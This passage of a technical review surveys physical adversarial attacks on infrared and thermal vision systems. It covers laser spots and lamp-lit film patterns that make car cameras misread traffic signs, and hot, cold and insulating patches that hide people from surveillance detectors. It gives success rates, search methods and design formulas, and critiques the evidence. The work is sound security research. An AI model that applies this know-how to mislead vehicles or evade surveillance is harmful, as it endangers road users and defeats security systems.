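| Random topology | 5.33% |

A free-pixel patch could reproduce any of the curved grids, so the best free-pixel patch must fool the model at least as well as the best curved grid. The search failed to find that patch with the same number of queries. An attacker who knew the model's weights might get a very different result.

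Straight segments did hardly better than a random layout, and the difference of about five images out of 300 could be chance. Straight lines can still be useful in other designs. The straight grid by Tiliwalidi and colleagues, adapted to the same task, reached 19.33% on the same model. In this design, curves helped greatly, and Hu and colleagues found the same large gap between the curved grid and the alternatives on the three other models they tested.

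Restricting a pattern too tightly can also make an attack less effective. Zimmer and colleagues varied the size of their squares on sign images of 32 by 32 pixels while keeping the total covered area the same. The attack, which aimed to make speed limits look like the lowest limit, succeeded on average in 83.3% of cases with single pixels, 88.4% with squares two pixels wide and 75.5% with squares four pixels wide. Larger squares leave fewer arrangements to search, but when the squares are too large, too few of those arrangements work.

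Designers sometimes accept a lower success rate in digital tests to get a pattern they can build. When Tiliwalidi and colleagues varied the number of cells in their grid, a coarse grid had the highest digital success rate, 83.89%, but they used a finer one that scored 80.00%. The coarse grid left large gaps, and they found that it deformed too much when seen from the side. A wider grid would have raised the digital success rate to as much as 97.78%, but it would have extended past the person's body.

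### Searching without gradients

A gradient shows which way to change each parameter to reduce the loss. Infrared attackers often don't have one, so they have to try patterns and compare the results. They may not have the model's weights, and even with the weights they cannot differentiate through a switch that turns a grid cell on or off, or through a real lamp and camera.

Zimmer and colleagues use local random search, which starts with a random set of squares and queries the model for class scores. It then replaces some of the squares with new random ones and keeps the change only if the margin falls. It replaces fewer squares over time, moving from large changes to small refinements.

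Other methods keep a whole population of candidates. A genetic algorithm selects the better ones, combines parts of them and adds random changes. Differential evolution makes new candidates from the differences between existing ones, and particle swarm optimisation moves all candidates towards the best found so far. The results below come from digital tests, with the average number of queries per image in brackets:

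| Method | Zimmer and colleagues, signs | Tiliwalidi and colleagues, people |
|---|---|---|
| Local random search | 90.6% (123.4) | not tested |
| Genetic algorithm | 88.8% (154.9) | 80.0% (117.5) |
| Evolution strategy | 87.2% (162.0) | not tested |
| Particle swarm | 86.4% (150.4) | 62.5% (188.4) |
| Differential evolution | not tested | 74.7% (143.3) |
| Random patterns | 45.4% (1) | 58.6% (253.3) |

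The two columns come from different tasks, so results can only be compared within a column. On signs, random placement had only one try per image. Keeping the best of 123 random patterns would have been a fairer baseline and would surely have beaten 45.4%. On people, random search used more queries than the genetic algorithm and still did worse, which is stronger evidence that the genetic algorithm used information from its earlier attempts.

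The search method seems to matter less than the pattern family. On signs, the four real search methods differ by only about four percentage points. Hu and colleagues lost 18 points on OpenAI CLIP when they replaced their improved differential evolution with the standard version, but 64 when they replaced the curved grid with free pixels.

A physical attack also takes more work than the query counts in the table suggest, since they apply to one pattern for one fixed image. For their physical patterns, Zimmer and colleagues added simulated viewing conditions and allowed 2,500 queries, which took about four minutes per pattern. UCGP tries about 5,000 candidates, each on several images and under several simulated conditions, to find its single universal patch.

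### Three ways to reach a physical result

Some studies are entirely digital. Chen and colleagues, for example, added their QR-code patterns directly to infrared image files. This makes experiments cheap and easy to repeat, and it lets researchers test every attack on the same images. But the results show only how the model responds to edited images, not whether anyone could make the pattern or whether a camera would record it.

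The most common approach is to simulate patterns first, so that attackers can try thousands on a computer and build only the best few. They often base the simulation on measurements. Xu and colleagues measured how their printer changed colours, and Zimmer and colleagues measured how their lamp changed a sign's colours at different levels of daylight.

An attack's success rate can be lower or higher in physical tests than in digital ones. The rate for UCGP fell from 94% in digital tests to between 71% and 74% in physical ones, while the rate for the grid by Tiliwalidi and colleagues rose from 80% to 92% against the detector YOLOv3. Neither comparison isolates the effect of building the pattern, because the digital and physical tests also used different people and scenes.

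The ranking of attacks can also change between digital and physical tests. Tiliwalidi and colleagues compared four thermal attacks. One using curved strips ranked first in digital tests (76.2%) but third in physical tests (67.2%). An attack using hot and cold blocks scored only 52.3% digitally but 86.3% physically. The comparison is rough because their own digital figure averages six detectors, while their physical one comes from a single detector. Still, it gives little reason to choose between physical attacks by their digital scores alone.

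You et al. used a third method, searching directly on the physical set-up. They attached infrared lamps to a plate on a track and held the plate still while a genetic algorithm tried different brightness levels. For each attempt, the camera took a real picture, the optical-flow network estimated the motion, and the algorithm used the result to choose the next brightness levels. The pictures already included lens blur, sensor noise and reflections, so the researchers did not have to model them.

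Each attempt takes real time, however, and the search tests patterns only under laboratory conditions. A pattern may therefore depend on one camera or one arrangement of lights, much as a simulated pattern may depend on errors in the simulator. The method also suits lamps far better than cold patches, which someone would have to rearrange by hand for every attempt. You et al. argue that the method makes failure much less likely, but they did not run a simulated version of their attack for comparison, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

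### Checking a simulator against real images

Zimmer and colleagues checked their simulator with 100 photographs of traffic signs, half of them taken with an infrared lamp switched on. They ran the same search on the real infrared images and on images with simulated infrared colours. The attack succeeded on 100% of the real infrared images and on 88% to 94% of the simulated ones, depending on the number of squares. It also needed an average of 11 to 42 queries on the real images, compared with 77 to 164 on the simulated ones. They concluded that the simulator is a close worst-case model, and that patterns should on average work better in reality than in simulation.

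This is reassuring about the colours, but it tests only part of the process. The photographs show signs with and without infrared light, but none shows a projected pattern. The search must therefore have placed the squares digitally in both cases, without the blur, misalignment or uneven light of a real projection. Outdoors, with real film and a stationary camera, the attack caused a yield sign to be classified as a priority road sign with a success rate of only 70%.

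The sample also has only 50 infrared images, so the difference between 94% and 100% is three images, and even a perfect score is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. Because every setting scored 100% on the real images, there is also no way to tell whether the simulator ranks patterns correctly.

The main limitation is that the result applies to only one lamp and one way of modelling its colours. This simulator underestimated the attack's success, but others can overestimate it, as shown by the drop in UCGP's success after its patterns were built. A thermal simulator would also have to model heat flow, emissivity and automatic contrast correctly, none of which affects light from a lamp on a sign. A stronger test would be to predict how often each pattern succeeds at each distance and angle, then build the patterns, including some predicted to fail, and compare the results.

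## Near-infrared light cast on signs, faces and vehicles

Early near-infrared attacks shone lamps at a face or straight into a camera. More recent ones light a traffic sign and let the camera record the reflection, which gives the attacker more control over the network's mistake. All of them require a camera that records near-infrared light, and the evidence that road vehicles have such cameras is weaker than readers might assume from the attacks' high success rates.

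Face recognition was an early target. In *Invisible Mask* (2018), Zhou, Tang and colleagues put several infrared emitters inside a hat to light the wearer's face and help them evade recognition. The emitters move with the head, so nobody has to aim them. But Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2024) point out in *Invisible Reflections* that the method works only at short distances. It is therefore of little use against a camera in an approaching car.

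### Lamps aimed at a car

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *I Can See the Light* (2021), tested a complete commercial car, a Tesla Model 3. They put infrared lamps inside a miniature traffic light, which looked unlit to people nearby. The car's display showed a red light and, when the lamp was brighter, also a stop line. This worked from up to about 10 metres away. The car evidently did not check whether the traffic light was a plausible size. Wang and colleagues report what the display showed, but do not report that the car braked.

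Creating false vehicles was harder because the car combines the pictures from three forward cameras, and disturbing only one would not have changed what the car detected. When infrared light interfered with all three but only partly blinded one, the display showed two vehicles and a pedestrian where there was only one vehicle. When the light blinded all three, the car warned its driver.

Wang and colleagues also attacked how a car works out its own position. Many self-driving systems pick out distinctive points in each video frame and calculate the car's movement from how those points shift. In an indoor car park with no satellite signal, the researchers set up dozens of identical blinking infrared lamps and drove a research car past them. The software used the lamps as landmarks and confused one with another. The calculated path broke into pieces, and at one point it showed the car rising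 into the air. The car needed six interventions in about 430 metres, even though it also carried lidar and radar.

These demonstrations show that such errors can happen, but without success rates they don't show how often. Most took place at night because sunlight contains a lot of near-infrared light.

The same study includes a rare test of whether people can see near-infrared light. Of 100 men and 100 women aged 18 to 50, seven could see light with wavelengths above 780 nanometres, and none could see light above 900. Most cameras respond more strongly to the shorter wavelengths, so an attacker who wants a strong signal has to accept that a few people may see the light.

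### A laser spot on a sign

Sato and colleagues pointed an infrared laser at a traffic sign. Because the sign stays still, the laser does not have to follow a moving car, as a lamp aimed at the car's cameras would. A laser beam spreads little over distance, so it makes a compact, bright spot. The sign's slightly rough surface scatters the light into speckle, a random grain of bright and dark points, which the camera records as part of the sign.

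The attacker can adjust only four numbers: the spot's diameter, its brightness, and its horizontal and vertical position. The spot is round because Sato and colleagues chose the shape that is easiest to make. Raising the laser's power makes the spot brighter, but the attacker has little control over its colour. A laser emits practically one wavelength, and each pixel in the camera's sensor measures only how much light reaches it. The spot's colour depends on the camera because the tiny red, green and blue filters over the pixels let through different fractions of the infrared light.

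When only four numbers define the spot of light, a search usually finds the best possible spot. But even that spot may be unable to produce one particular wrong answer, and Zimmer and colleagues say this is why earlier infrared attacks on signs were untargeted. Sato and colleagues accepted any error, including the system missing the sign altogether.

Their results also show that the attacker has little control over the type of error. In night-time tests from a moving car, one network misread a speed limit sign in at least 99% of frames, but gave the wrong answer their simulation predicted in only 0% to 31%, depending on the car's speed.

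### How well the laser worked

Sato and colleagues tested two kinds of sign recogniser. A single-stage recogniser finds and names signs with one network, while a two-stage recogniser uses one network to cut the sign out of the picture and another to name it. For most of the two-stage tests, the researchers cut out the signs by hand, which removes a possible source of failure. To check whether this mattered, they shifted the cut-outs, and the attack still worked with shifts of up to about 8% of the sign's size.

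In indoor tests with the main camera, the attack succeeded in 100% of trials against every network. The researchers then tried four cameras, two of them made for cars, each with two networks on stop signs and two on speed limit signs. The success rate was 100% in 15 of these 16 combinations and 90% in the other.

For comparison, a randomly placed spot caused errors in 0% to 20% of trials on stop signs, depending on the network, and in 10% to 100% on speed limit signs. Careful placement was therefore essential against stop signs, but one detector failed on the speed limit sign wherever the spot landed.

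Outdoors, the researchers drove towards the signs at 5, 8 and 13 km/h, starting 12 metres away. The lowest success rate they reported was 80.5% of frames, for a stop sign in daylight at the highest speed. With the same camera, the attack on speed limit signs worked in at least 99% of frames. With the other automotive camera, success rates ranged from 89% to 100%.

In other tests, some attacks worked only under narrow conditions. The researchers designed one for YOLOv3, a general-purpose object detector, with the camera 6 metres from a stop sign. It succeeded every time at 6 metres and never at 4, 5 or 7. Attacks on two-stage recognisers were less affected by changes in distance, probably because these systems resize the sign before classifying it. Resizing does not correct for a change in viewing angle, and moving the camera sideways reduced success more than moving it forwards or back.

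The sign's colour also mattered. Spots designed on a small network transferred to three larger ones every time on speed limit signs, but on stop signs they never transferred to ResNet-50 or DenseNet-121, another widely used image classifier. Sato and colleagues attribute the failures to the low contrast between the spot and the red surface.

The laser itself is also dangerous. In one configuration, the beam's intensity before the lenses spread it out was nearly 175 times the exposure limit for eyes.

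### The colour of a lit pixel

Zimmer and colleagues replaced the laser with a lamp and a printed film. To simulate the result they needed to know how infrared light changes the colour that a camera records. Their model is

IR_c = VIS_c + ρ_c · VIS_r

where c stands for red, green or blue. VIS_c is the pixel's value in that channel under ordinary light, VIS_r is its red value, and IR_c is its value with the lamp on. Each channel thus gains some multiple ρ_c of the red value.

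Take a pixel on a stop sign with red, green and blue values of 120, 30 and 40, on a scale from 0 to 255. Suppose the multiples are 0.8 for red, 0.3 for green and 0.4 for blue. (These are invented for the example, not measurements.) Then:

- red rises to 120 + 0.8 × 120 = 216
- green rises to 30 + 0.3 × 120 = 66
- blue rises to 40 + 0.4 × 120 = 88

The dark red pixel becomes a bright, slightly pink red. Under the same lamp, a dark blue pixel with values of 20, 40 and 120 would change only slightly, to 36, 46 and 128, because it has so little red to multiply.

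The model in effect uses the amount of red light a surface reflects to estimate how much near-infrared it reflects. This is reasonable because the two are adjacent in the spectrum, but it can fail. Some black dyes absorb visible light but reflect near-infrared strongly, so the model would predict almost no change where the camera records a large one.

The multiples shrink as daylight gets stronger. Before applying them, Zimmer and colleagues had to adjust the brightness of the sign images, because many photographs in the public collections are over- or underexposed, which would have hidden the lamp's effect.

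### Why shade allows targeted errors

At a given level of daylight, the model leaves each pixel only two possible colours. It keeps its ordinary colour where the film blocks the lamp and takes on its infrared colour where the lamp reaches it. Let P be 1 for a shaded pixel and 0 for a lit one. The attacked image is then, pixel by pixel,

x′ = P · x + (1 − P) · IR(x)

The attacker cannot choose the colours but can choose where each one goes. In many of the digital tests, the pattern shaded up to 192 squares on a 16-by-16 grid, whereas Sato and colleagues had four numbers to adjust. There are more than 10⁶⁰ ways to pick 192 of the 256 squares, although squares outside the sign make no difference.

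This variety makes targeted errors feasible. Every border between light and shade creates an edge, and well-placed edges can resemble parts of another sign. The search can therefore raise the score of one chosen wrong sign, whereas a single spot mostly lowers the score of the correct sign.

In digital tests that simulated dim light, the attack made German speed limit signs look like the lowest limit in 96% of images and like the highest in almost 100%. It made stop signs look like speed limit signs in 76%. On American signs, from a dataset with fewer classes, all three rates were above 98%.

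Zimmer and colleagues could not compare their attack with the laser because they did not have its code. Instead, they compared it with two patch-placement methods that other researchers had developed for thermal attacks, adapted to road signs. In an untargeted digital test, those methods succeeded in 75% and 83% of images, against 95% for the film patterns. The higher rate supports the claim that more freedom in shape and position helps the attack.

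### Five attacks on real signs

For the physical tests, Zimmer and colleagues chose one representative error for each of five scenarios and made ten patterns for it. Three scenarios are targeted: lowering a speed limit so that the car brakes, raising a speed limit so that it accelerates, and turning a stop sign into a speed limit. The other two are causing any wrong reading and hiding the sign from a detector. The success rates were:

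| Scenario | Indoors | Outdoors, still camera | 10 km/h | 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the speed limit | 100% | 90% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Raise the speed limit | 100% | 80% | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| Stop sign to speed limit | 100% | 100% | 96.3% | 84.5% |
| Any wrong sign | 100% | 100% | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Hide the sign | 100% | 100% | 79.8% | 85.7% |

Each figure for a still camera comes from ten patterns, so 80% and 100% differ by only two patterns. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%.

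The figures for a moving car are percentages of video frames, and the highest, 99.4%, corresponds to one failure in a 163-frame video. The drives produced 1,158 attacked images in total, an average of about 116 for each combination of scenario and speed.

The untargeted attack did worse from the moving car than all three targeted ones, even though any wrong answer counted as a success. The scenarios used different signs and patterns, and Zimmer and colleagues note that the car's path varied and that the tests took several hours. The results from the moving car are therefore a poor basis for judging which type of attack is easier.

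The perfect indoor scores also depend on the camera's position. Zimmer and colleagues tested the attack that raises a speed limit from 17 camera positions. The average success rate was about 91%, but at the worst position only five of the ten patterns worked. They attribute the weaker results to steep viewing angles and the lamp's reflection on the sign. In a separate indoor test with an automotive camera, nine of ten patterns for lowering the speed limit worked.

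### Transfer between networks

Zimmer and colleagues measured transfer in an untargeted digital test with dim light. Each row below is the network used to design the attack, and each column is the network attacked. Swin Transformer and ConvNeXt are large modern image classifiers.

| Designed on | Small network | ResNet-50 | Swin Transformer | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 95.2% | 74.9% | 57.8% | 57.6% |
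| ResNet-50 | 71.1% | 97.6% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| Swin Transformer | 72.6% | 75.6% | 97.1% | 67.0% |
| ConvNeXt | 72.8% | 77.4% | 68.8% | 97.2% |

Success rates fall from at least 95% on the original network to between 56% and 77% on another. Some of the remaining success may have little to do with the pattern's design, because random patterns fooled the small network in about 45% of images in a similar test. Hiding attacks transferred better between two detectors, succeeding about 93% of the time in both directions.

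Zimmer and colleagues conclude that an attacker does not need access to the network in the victim's car. Their figures support this for untargeted and hiding attacks, but they report no transfer results for targeted attacks. A pattern that makes one network read "120" could make another read "80" or "stop". The missing results are the main gap in the evidence on transfer, because targeted errors are the most dangerous.

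### Patterns that change over time

The spinning display that Kühr and colleagues built in 2026 can show only a full circle or simple sectors of one, and the researchers looked for any misreading rather than a particular one. But unlike with a fixed film, the attacker can change the shape remotely, or switch the light on for one vehicle and off for the next.

The display relies on the camera's exposure time. At any instant only a thin line of lights is on, and the picture builds up as the line turns. The camera records the full shape only if

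t ≥ 1/f

where t is the exposure time and f is the number of turns per second. With a shorter exposure, the camera records only a fragment. Cameras use short exposures in bright light, so Kühr and colleagues designed the attack for dawn and night.

### Do car cameras lack the filter?

The sign attacks all assume that the camera has no infrared-cut filter. In their talk slides, Zimmer and colleagues list the missing filter as part of what the attacker knows about the target.

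They write that modern vehicles often lack such filters, and give the Tesla Model 3 as an example. Sato and colleagues also name the Model 3, but note that manufacturers rarely disclose such details. Both papers cite Wang and colleagues for this car, so much of the evidence about Tesla comes from a single 2021 study.

Wang and colleagues showed that the car responded to infrared lamps, so its forward cameras must have recorded at least some near-infrared light, but they did not report taking the cameras apart. The lamps shone directly at the car, whereas light reflected off a sign is much weaker, so a partial filter might let through enough light from the lamps but not from a sign. Tesla may also have changed its cameras since then.

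The evidence for other manufacturers is less direct. Zimmer and colleagues name systems by Mobileye and Mercedes as sensitive to near-infrared. They also cite a recent camera module sold without an infrared filter and patents on infrared-sensitive vehicle cameras, though a patent shows only that a company has considered a design. The assumption is plausible because leaving out the filter saves money and helps the camera see at night, but none of this evidence shows what share of cars on the road it fits.

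The experiments also leave open whether automotive cameras are vulnerable as sold. Sato and colleagues removed the infrared filter from one of their two automotive cameras, so their results with it only show what happens without a filter. Zimmer and colleagues did most of their physical tests with a general-purpose camera module that had no filter.

Of these studies, only Wang and colleagues' tested a complete commercial car, and it cast no patterns on signs. For the sign attacks, Sato and colleagues and Zimmer and colleagues mounted their own cameras in a car and ran the images through networks trained on public datasets. A production car might reject the same attack because it uses a different network, combines many frames before deciding, or compares the sign with a map. Zimmer and colleagues argue that maps are often missing or out of date, and that a car would probably brake if its camera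 detected a limit of 20 and its map listed 80, but they did not test this on a car.

The colour model might not work for the Model 3's front and side cameras either. According to Wang and colleagues, these have red, clear and blue pixels instead of the usual red, green and blue, and clear pixels respond to a much wider range of wavelengths. An attacker would have to measure the multiples again for such a camera, because patterns designed with the old ones might fail.

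Manufacturers could resolve much of this uncertainty. Zimmer and colleagues sent their findings and a proposed defence to Mercedes, Mobileye, Tesla, Sony and the sensor maker OnSemi. Their paper reports no replies but directs readers to a project page for them. Wang and colleagues do not mention contacting Tesla. Neither paper includes a manufacturer's confirmation or denial that its production cars are vulnerable.

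### Cameras that use near-infrared on purpose

It is much safer to assume that night surveillance cameras are sensitive to near-infrared light, because they are designed to be. Many of them keep an infrared-cut filter in place during the day and move it aside after dark, when near-infrared lamps around the lens light the scene. Some face-recognition systems for access control are also designed to work in near-infrared.

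The attacker may not need a lamp, because the camera has its own near-infrared lamps. Clothes that differ in visible colour often reflect similar amounts of near-infrared, so they appear as similar shades of grey, and printed patterns can fade or disappear. This leaves a person detector with less colour and texture to use. Materials that reflect unusually much or little near-infrared can add bright or dark shapes to the person's outline. Retroreflective material, which sends light back towards its source, looks especially bright because the lamps are so close to the lens.

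Such an attack emits no light and has no effect in near-infrared while the camera's daytime filter is in place. People on the street can see the material, so its concealment there depends on whether it looks ordinary. A passer-by may take it for trim on a jacket, but a guard watching the night-time feed could see a glaring stripe.

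## Hot and cold patterns against thermal detectors

Most attacks on thermal cameras try to hide a person from a detector. The attacker adds hotter or colder areas to the person's silhouette until the detector's confidence drops below its threshold.

### Four ways to change a thermal image

Adding heat gives strong contrast but soft edges. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs*, measured a lit bulb with a thermal camera and found that the temperature fell from the centre outwards in a bell curve. The bulb stays hot only as long as its battery lasts, and anyone nearby can see it. Warm blocks are easier to hide because they fit inside clothing. Hu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Infrared Blocks*, used blocks that stayed at about 53 °C for six hours.

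Removing heat produces dark areas instead, also with soft edges. Cold patches can also be hidden from passers-by under clothing. Hu and colleagues' patches stayed near 24 °C for four hours, and those of Tiliwalidi and colleagues lasted up to ten hours.

Insulation keeps body heat from reaching the outer surface, so the surface settles close to air temperature. It needs no power and never runs out, but it produces little contrast when the air is as warm as skin. If the insulation is outermost, the pattern has fairly sharp edges but passers-by can see it. Covering it with cloth hides it but softens the edges.

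An emissivity pattern keeps its sharp edges, and a fixed one lasts as long as its material. But it has to be on the outside, where passers-by can see it, because cloth covering it would radiate with its own emissivity.

Emissivity patterns can also be faint. Chen and colleagues' switchable panel changes its emissivity by 0.32. A blackbody emits 497 watts per square metre at 33 °C and 441 at 24 °C, so for a surface at 33 °C in surroundings at 24 °C, the panel's switch changes the outgoing radiation by 0.32 × (497 − 441), or about 18 watts per square metre. Cooling the surface by 2.8 °C would have the same effect. They measured an apparent temperature difference of 2 to 3 °C. In the same example, skin and a cold patch differ by 9 °C.

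### The bulb board

Zhu, Li and colleagues made the first physical attack on a thermal person detector with a board of bulbs that a person holds in front of the body. They optimised only the positions of the bulbs. In simulation, the brightness at any point of the board is

brightness = background + Σ s · exp(−dᵢ² / 2σ²)

where dᵢ is the distance to the i-th bulb, and s and σ are the height and width of the measured bell curve. Letting the optimiser choose every pixel lowered the detector's average precision further, but it produced a fine noise that nobody could build from warm objects. With 9 bulbs, average precision fell by 46% in simulation, with 22 by 64% and with 36 by 67%. They built the version with 22.

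In the physical test, actors walked the same path three times, once with the lit board, once with a blank board of the same size and once with no board. Each condition gave 1,853 video frames. Average precision fell by 34.48% with the lit board and by 14.91% with the blank one. The bulbs therefore account for 19.57 points of the drop, and the board itself for more than two fifths of it. In simulation, the same subtraction leaves 34.43 points for the bulbs (64.12 − 29.69).

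The blank board had no heat sources, so the 19.57-point difference could come from the added heat alone and does not show that the arrangement of the bulbs mattered. A board with 22 bulbs in random positions would have separated the effect of the heat from the effect of the arrangement.

The results on other detectors need the same caution. In simulation, the pattern made for YOLOv3 lowered the average precision of another detector, Cascade R-CNN, by only 11.60%, which is less than the drop a blank patch caused in YOLOv3. Designing the pattern on three detectors at once increased the drop to 35.28%, but Zhu and colleagues don't report the effect of a blank patch on Cascade R-CNN, so it is unclear how much of either drop came from the pattern itself.

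### Insulating clothing and learned shapes

A board works only from the front. In 2022 members of the same group covered a whole outfit with insulation in a pattern of squares like a QR code, so that the attack worked from several angles. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) later listed the outfit's drawbacks in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*. The group had designed the pattern flat, so the simulation differed greatly from a clothed body. The insulation was on the outside and looked strange, and making the outfit took seven people 15 days.

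Wei, Yu and Huang (2023), in *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations*, reduced the design to a single insulating patch. Insulation shows up as one nearly uniform grey, so the attacker can choose only its shape and its position. They optimised both together with a mask M, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel on the body:

x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · g

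Here x is the clean image, g is the grey of the insulation, and the patch covers the body where M is 1. Gradient descent lowers the detector's highest confidence score, while two further terms keep the patch buildable. One pushes the values of M towards 0 or 1 and limits the covered area. The other favours covered pixels whose neighbours are also covered, which gathers scattered dots into one piece. The optimization sets the piece's position and outline at the same time.

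Without the two extra terms, the digital attack succeeded on every image, but it produced scattered pixels rather than a patch that someone could cut out. With both terms, it produced such a patch and succeeded on 93.6% of images. Both shape and position contributed. The learned shape in random positions succeeded in 60% of cases, and ordinary shapes such as squares and triangles in the learned position succeeded in 54%. Ordinary shapes in random positions never succeeded, so merely covering part of the body was not enough in this test.

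In physical tests, the attack worked in 94.67% of frames from the front and 83.38% at 30 degrees to either side. Wei and colleagues write that it remains effective within 60 degrees, apparently meaning the whole arc from 30 degrees left to 30 degrees right, since they tested no wider angle. Some loss is unavoidable because a flat patch looks narrower from the side. At a viewing angle θ, its apparent width is multiplied by cos θ, so it loses 13% of its width at 30 degrees and half at 60 degrees. The curvature of the body hides still more. Wei and colleagues suggest placing at least six patches around the body to make the attack work from all sides, but they did not test this.

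The attack also weakened when the person sat down (76.70%) or stood 6 metres away instead of 4 (77.25%). Each of these figures comes from about 200 frames of one 20-second video, so small differences between them mean little.

The same method hid a vehicle from a detector for aerial images in 696 of 750 frames. A car is an easier surface to design for because it does not bend or change posture. Other researchers later used 3D modelling to design infrared stickers for cars, as Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report in *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems*.

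### Blocks, curves and grids

Wei, Yu and Huang needed the detector's weights to compute gradients, whereas the HotCold Block design needed only the detector's outputs. HotCold Block arranged hot and cold blocks in a nine-cell grid inside the clothing, and it worked only from the front. Hu, Yao and colleagues then replaced the fixed grid with a search that chose each block's position, length and angle. Their version used 7 blocks instead of 12.

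The search only slightly increased the share of people the detector missed. In the digital test with the chosen settings, optimised blocks hid 49.2% of people and random blocks hid 44.6%, so nearly all of this effect came from having blocks at all. The gap in average precision was larger, at 39.8% with optimised blocks and 57.4% with random ones, so optimisation did lower the detector's confidence more.

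The physical success rates were much higher, above 80% at 21 of 28 combinations of distance and angle, with a minimum of 40.8%. Hu and colleagues report no physical test with random blocks, so it is unclear how much of this success is due to the optimisation. Success rate and average precision conflicted at 8.6 metres and 120 degrees, where the attack hid the person in 86.4% of cases but average precision stayed at 100%.

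Later designs used only cold material. One from 2023 needed only two curved strips. In 2024, Tiliwalidi and colleagues repeated a grid pattern around the clothing so that part of it would face the camera from any direction. They tested it at 72 combinations of distance and angle, from 6 to 11 metres and all the way around the body. The pattern hid the wearer from YOLOv3 in every image at 34 of these combinations, and in 49% of images at the least successful.

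The grid did far worse against DETR, a detector built on a transformer, which can relate every part of an image to every other part. In digital tests it fooled DETR in only 6% of cases, compared with 80% for YOLOv3. It also fooled RetinaNet, which is not a transformer, in only 28% of cases, so the transformer design may be only part of the explanation.

### Designing clothes in three dimensions

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) give much better evidence that arrangement matters. They wrapped real thermal photographs, taken by day and night, indoors and outdoors, around 3D models of a body and its clothes. They then optimised the positions and orientations of identical insulating squares, checking the result from all sides. The real squares went inside the clothing, which looked ordinary from outside.

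The clothing succeeded against the detector YOLOv9 in 80.11% of cases indoors and 76.85% outdoors. With the squares in random positions, the rates were 26.53% and 23.03%. The material was the same, so the arrangement accounts for about 54 points in both settings. The contrast with the hot and cold blocks may come from the detector, the amount of material or the 3D simulation, and no experiment separates their effects.

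### Patterns that suit the background

Chen and colleagues asked whether one pattern can work everywhere. They optimised patterns to make the detector's internal features for a person resemble its features for the background. In a digital test against YOLOv5, the optimised patterns fooled the detector in 81% of images, compared with 5% for random patches of the same area.

The background turned out to matter a great deal. They made a general pattern, one for open country and one for the city, and tested all three as fixed patches. They then tested the last two on the switchable panel:

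| Pattern | Open country | City |
|---|---|---|
| General, fixed | 82.42% | 52.78% |
| Country, fixed | 91.18% | 31.03% |
| City, fixed | 68.57% | 80.43% |
| Country, switchable panel | 82.35% | 41.67% |
| City, switchable panel | 68.63% | 56.25% |

The fixed country pattern's success rate fell by 60 points when it was moved to the city, so being able to switch patterns is useful. However, the switchable panel reached only 56% in the city, and the highest outdoor rates all belong to fixed patches. The panel has 24 cells where the digital design had 48, and in simulation this coarser grid lowered the success rate by about seven points. The panel's weak contrast probably also reduced its success rate.

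The panel also does not yet sense its surroundings and choose a pattern by itself in real time, which Chen and colleagues list as future work.

### A universal cold patch

*Thermal Topology Collapse* describes the Universal Physical Patch Attack (UPPA), in which everyone wears the same pattern of cold patches. The paper calls it the first universal physical attack on infrared person detectors. That is doubtful, because the bulb board also used a single pattern, optimised over many pedestrians and carried by several people. UPPA is still a much more thorough test of how widely a single pattern works.

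The pattern is a 6 by 6 grid of cells, each filled or empty, with edges that can bend. Each edge is a quadratic Bézier curve:

B(t) = (1 − t)²P₀ + 2t(1 − t)P₁ + t²P₂

P₀ and P₂ are the corners at either end, and t runs from 0 to 1 along the edge. The curve bends towards P₁, which the optimiser can move only at right angles to the edge, by up to 0.45 of a cell's width. The bulge is largest at t = 0.5, where the curve has moved half as far as P₁. An edge therefore never bulges by more than 0.225 of a cell's width, which keeps neighbouring edges from crossing.

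The search is a particle swarm. Fifty candidate patterns start at random, and the program draws each one on all the images, with simulated folds and changes of view. A candidate scores well if the detector's average confidence is low. Over ten rounds, each candidate then moves towards the best pattern it has found itself and the best that any candidate has found:

new velocity = 0.9 × old velocity + 0.8 × (own best − position) + 0.7 × (group's best − position)

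For example, an edge might have a bend of 0.10 and a velocity of 0.05. If the candidate's own best bend is 0.20 and the group's best is 0.40, the new velocity is 0.045 + 0.08 + 0.21 = 0.335, and the bend becomes 0.435. The program resets any bend above 0.45 to 0.45.

The researchers tested UPPA digitally on nine detectors and five collections of thermal images:

| Dataset | Average success | Lowest | Highest |
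|---|---|---|---|
| FLIR v1.3 | 58.75% | 20.20% (DETR) | 89.91% (Faster R-CNN) |
| FLIR v2 | 63.44% | 24.39% (Deformable-DETR) | 94.78% (Faster R-CNN) |
| LLVIP | 72.12% | 45.45% (YOLOv3) | 97.17% (Mask R-CNN) |
| MFNet | 77.90% | 46.83% (DETR) | 95.16% (Mask R-CNN) |
| M3FD | 52.59% | 12.84% (DETR) | 91.74% (Mask R-CNN) |

The transformer detectors were again the hardest to fool on most datasets. The easiest were Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, which first propose regions that might contain an object and then classify them.

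In this table, "universal" means only that a single pattern was used across the people in one dataset, against one detector. The researchers made a new pattern for each pairing of detector and dataset, and apparently measured success on the same images they had used for the search.

A stricter test reused the patterns made on FLIR v1.3 on four other datasets. Against YOLOv3, the success rate was 62% on FLIR v1.3, 44% on FLIR v2, 41% on LLVIP, 77% on MFNet and 34% on M3FD. The paper's 51.75% average for this transfer includes the original dataset, and the average for the four new ones is 49%.

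In some cases, a pattern made for another setting outperformed the one made for the setting being tested. Against the detector YOLOX on LLVIP, the borrowed pattern succeeded in 94% of cases and the dedicated one in 53%. A thorough search on LLVIP would have found a pattern at least as good as the borrowed one, so the table may understate how effective such patterns can be.

Some of the high transfer rates between detectors are probably inflated, because the researchers seem to have counted only images where the pattern had already fooled the original detector, and those are likely to be easier. Patterns made on DETR fooled Mask R-CNN 90% of the time, Libra R-CNN 85% and RetinaNet 64.71%. These rates match 18 of 20, 17 of 20 and 11 of 17 images, while the 20.20% success rate on DETR itself matches 20 of 99.

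### UPPA on real people

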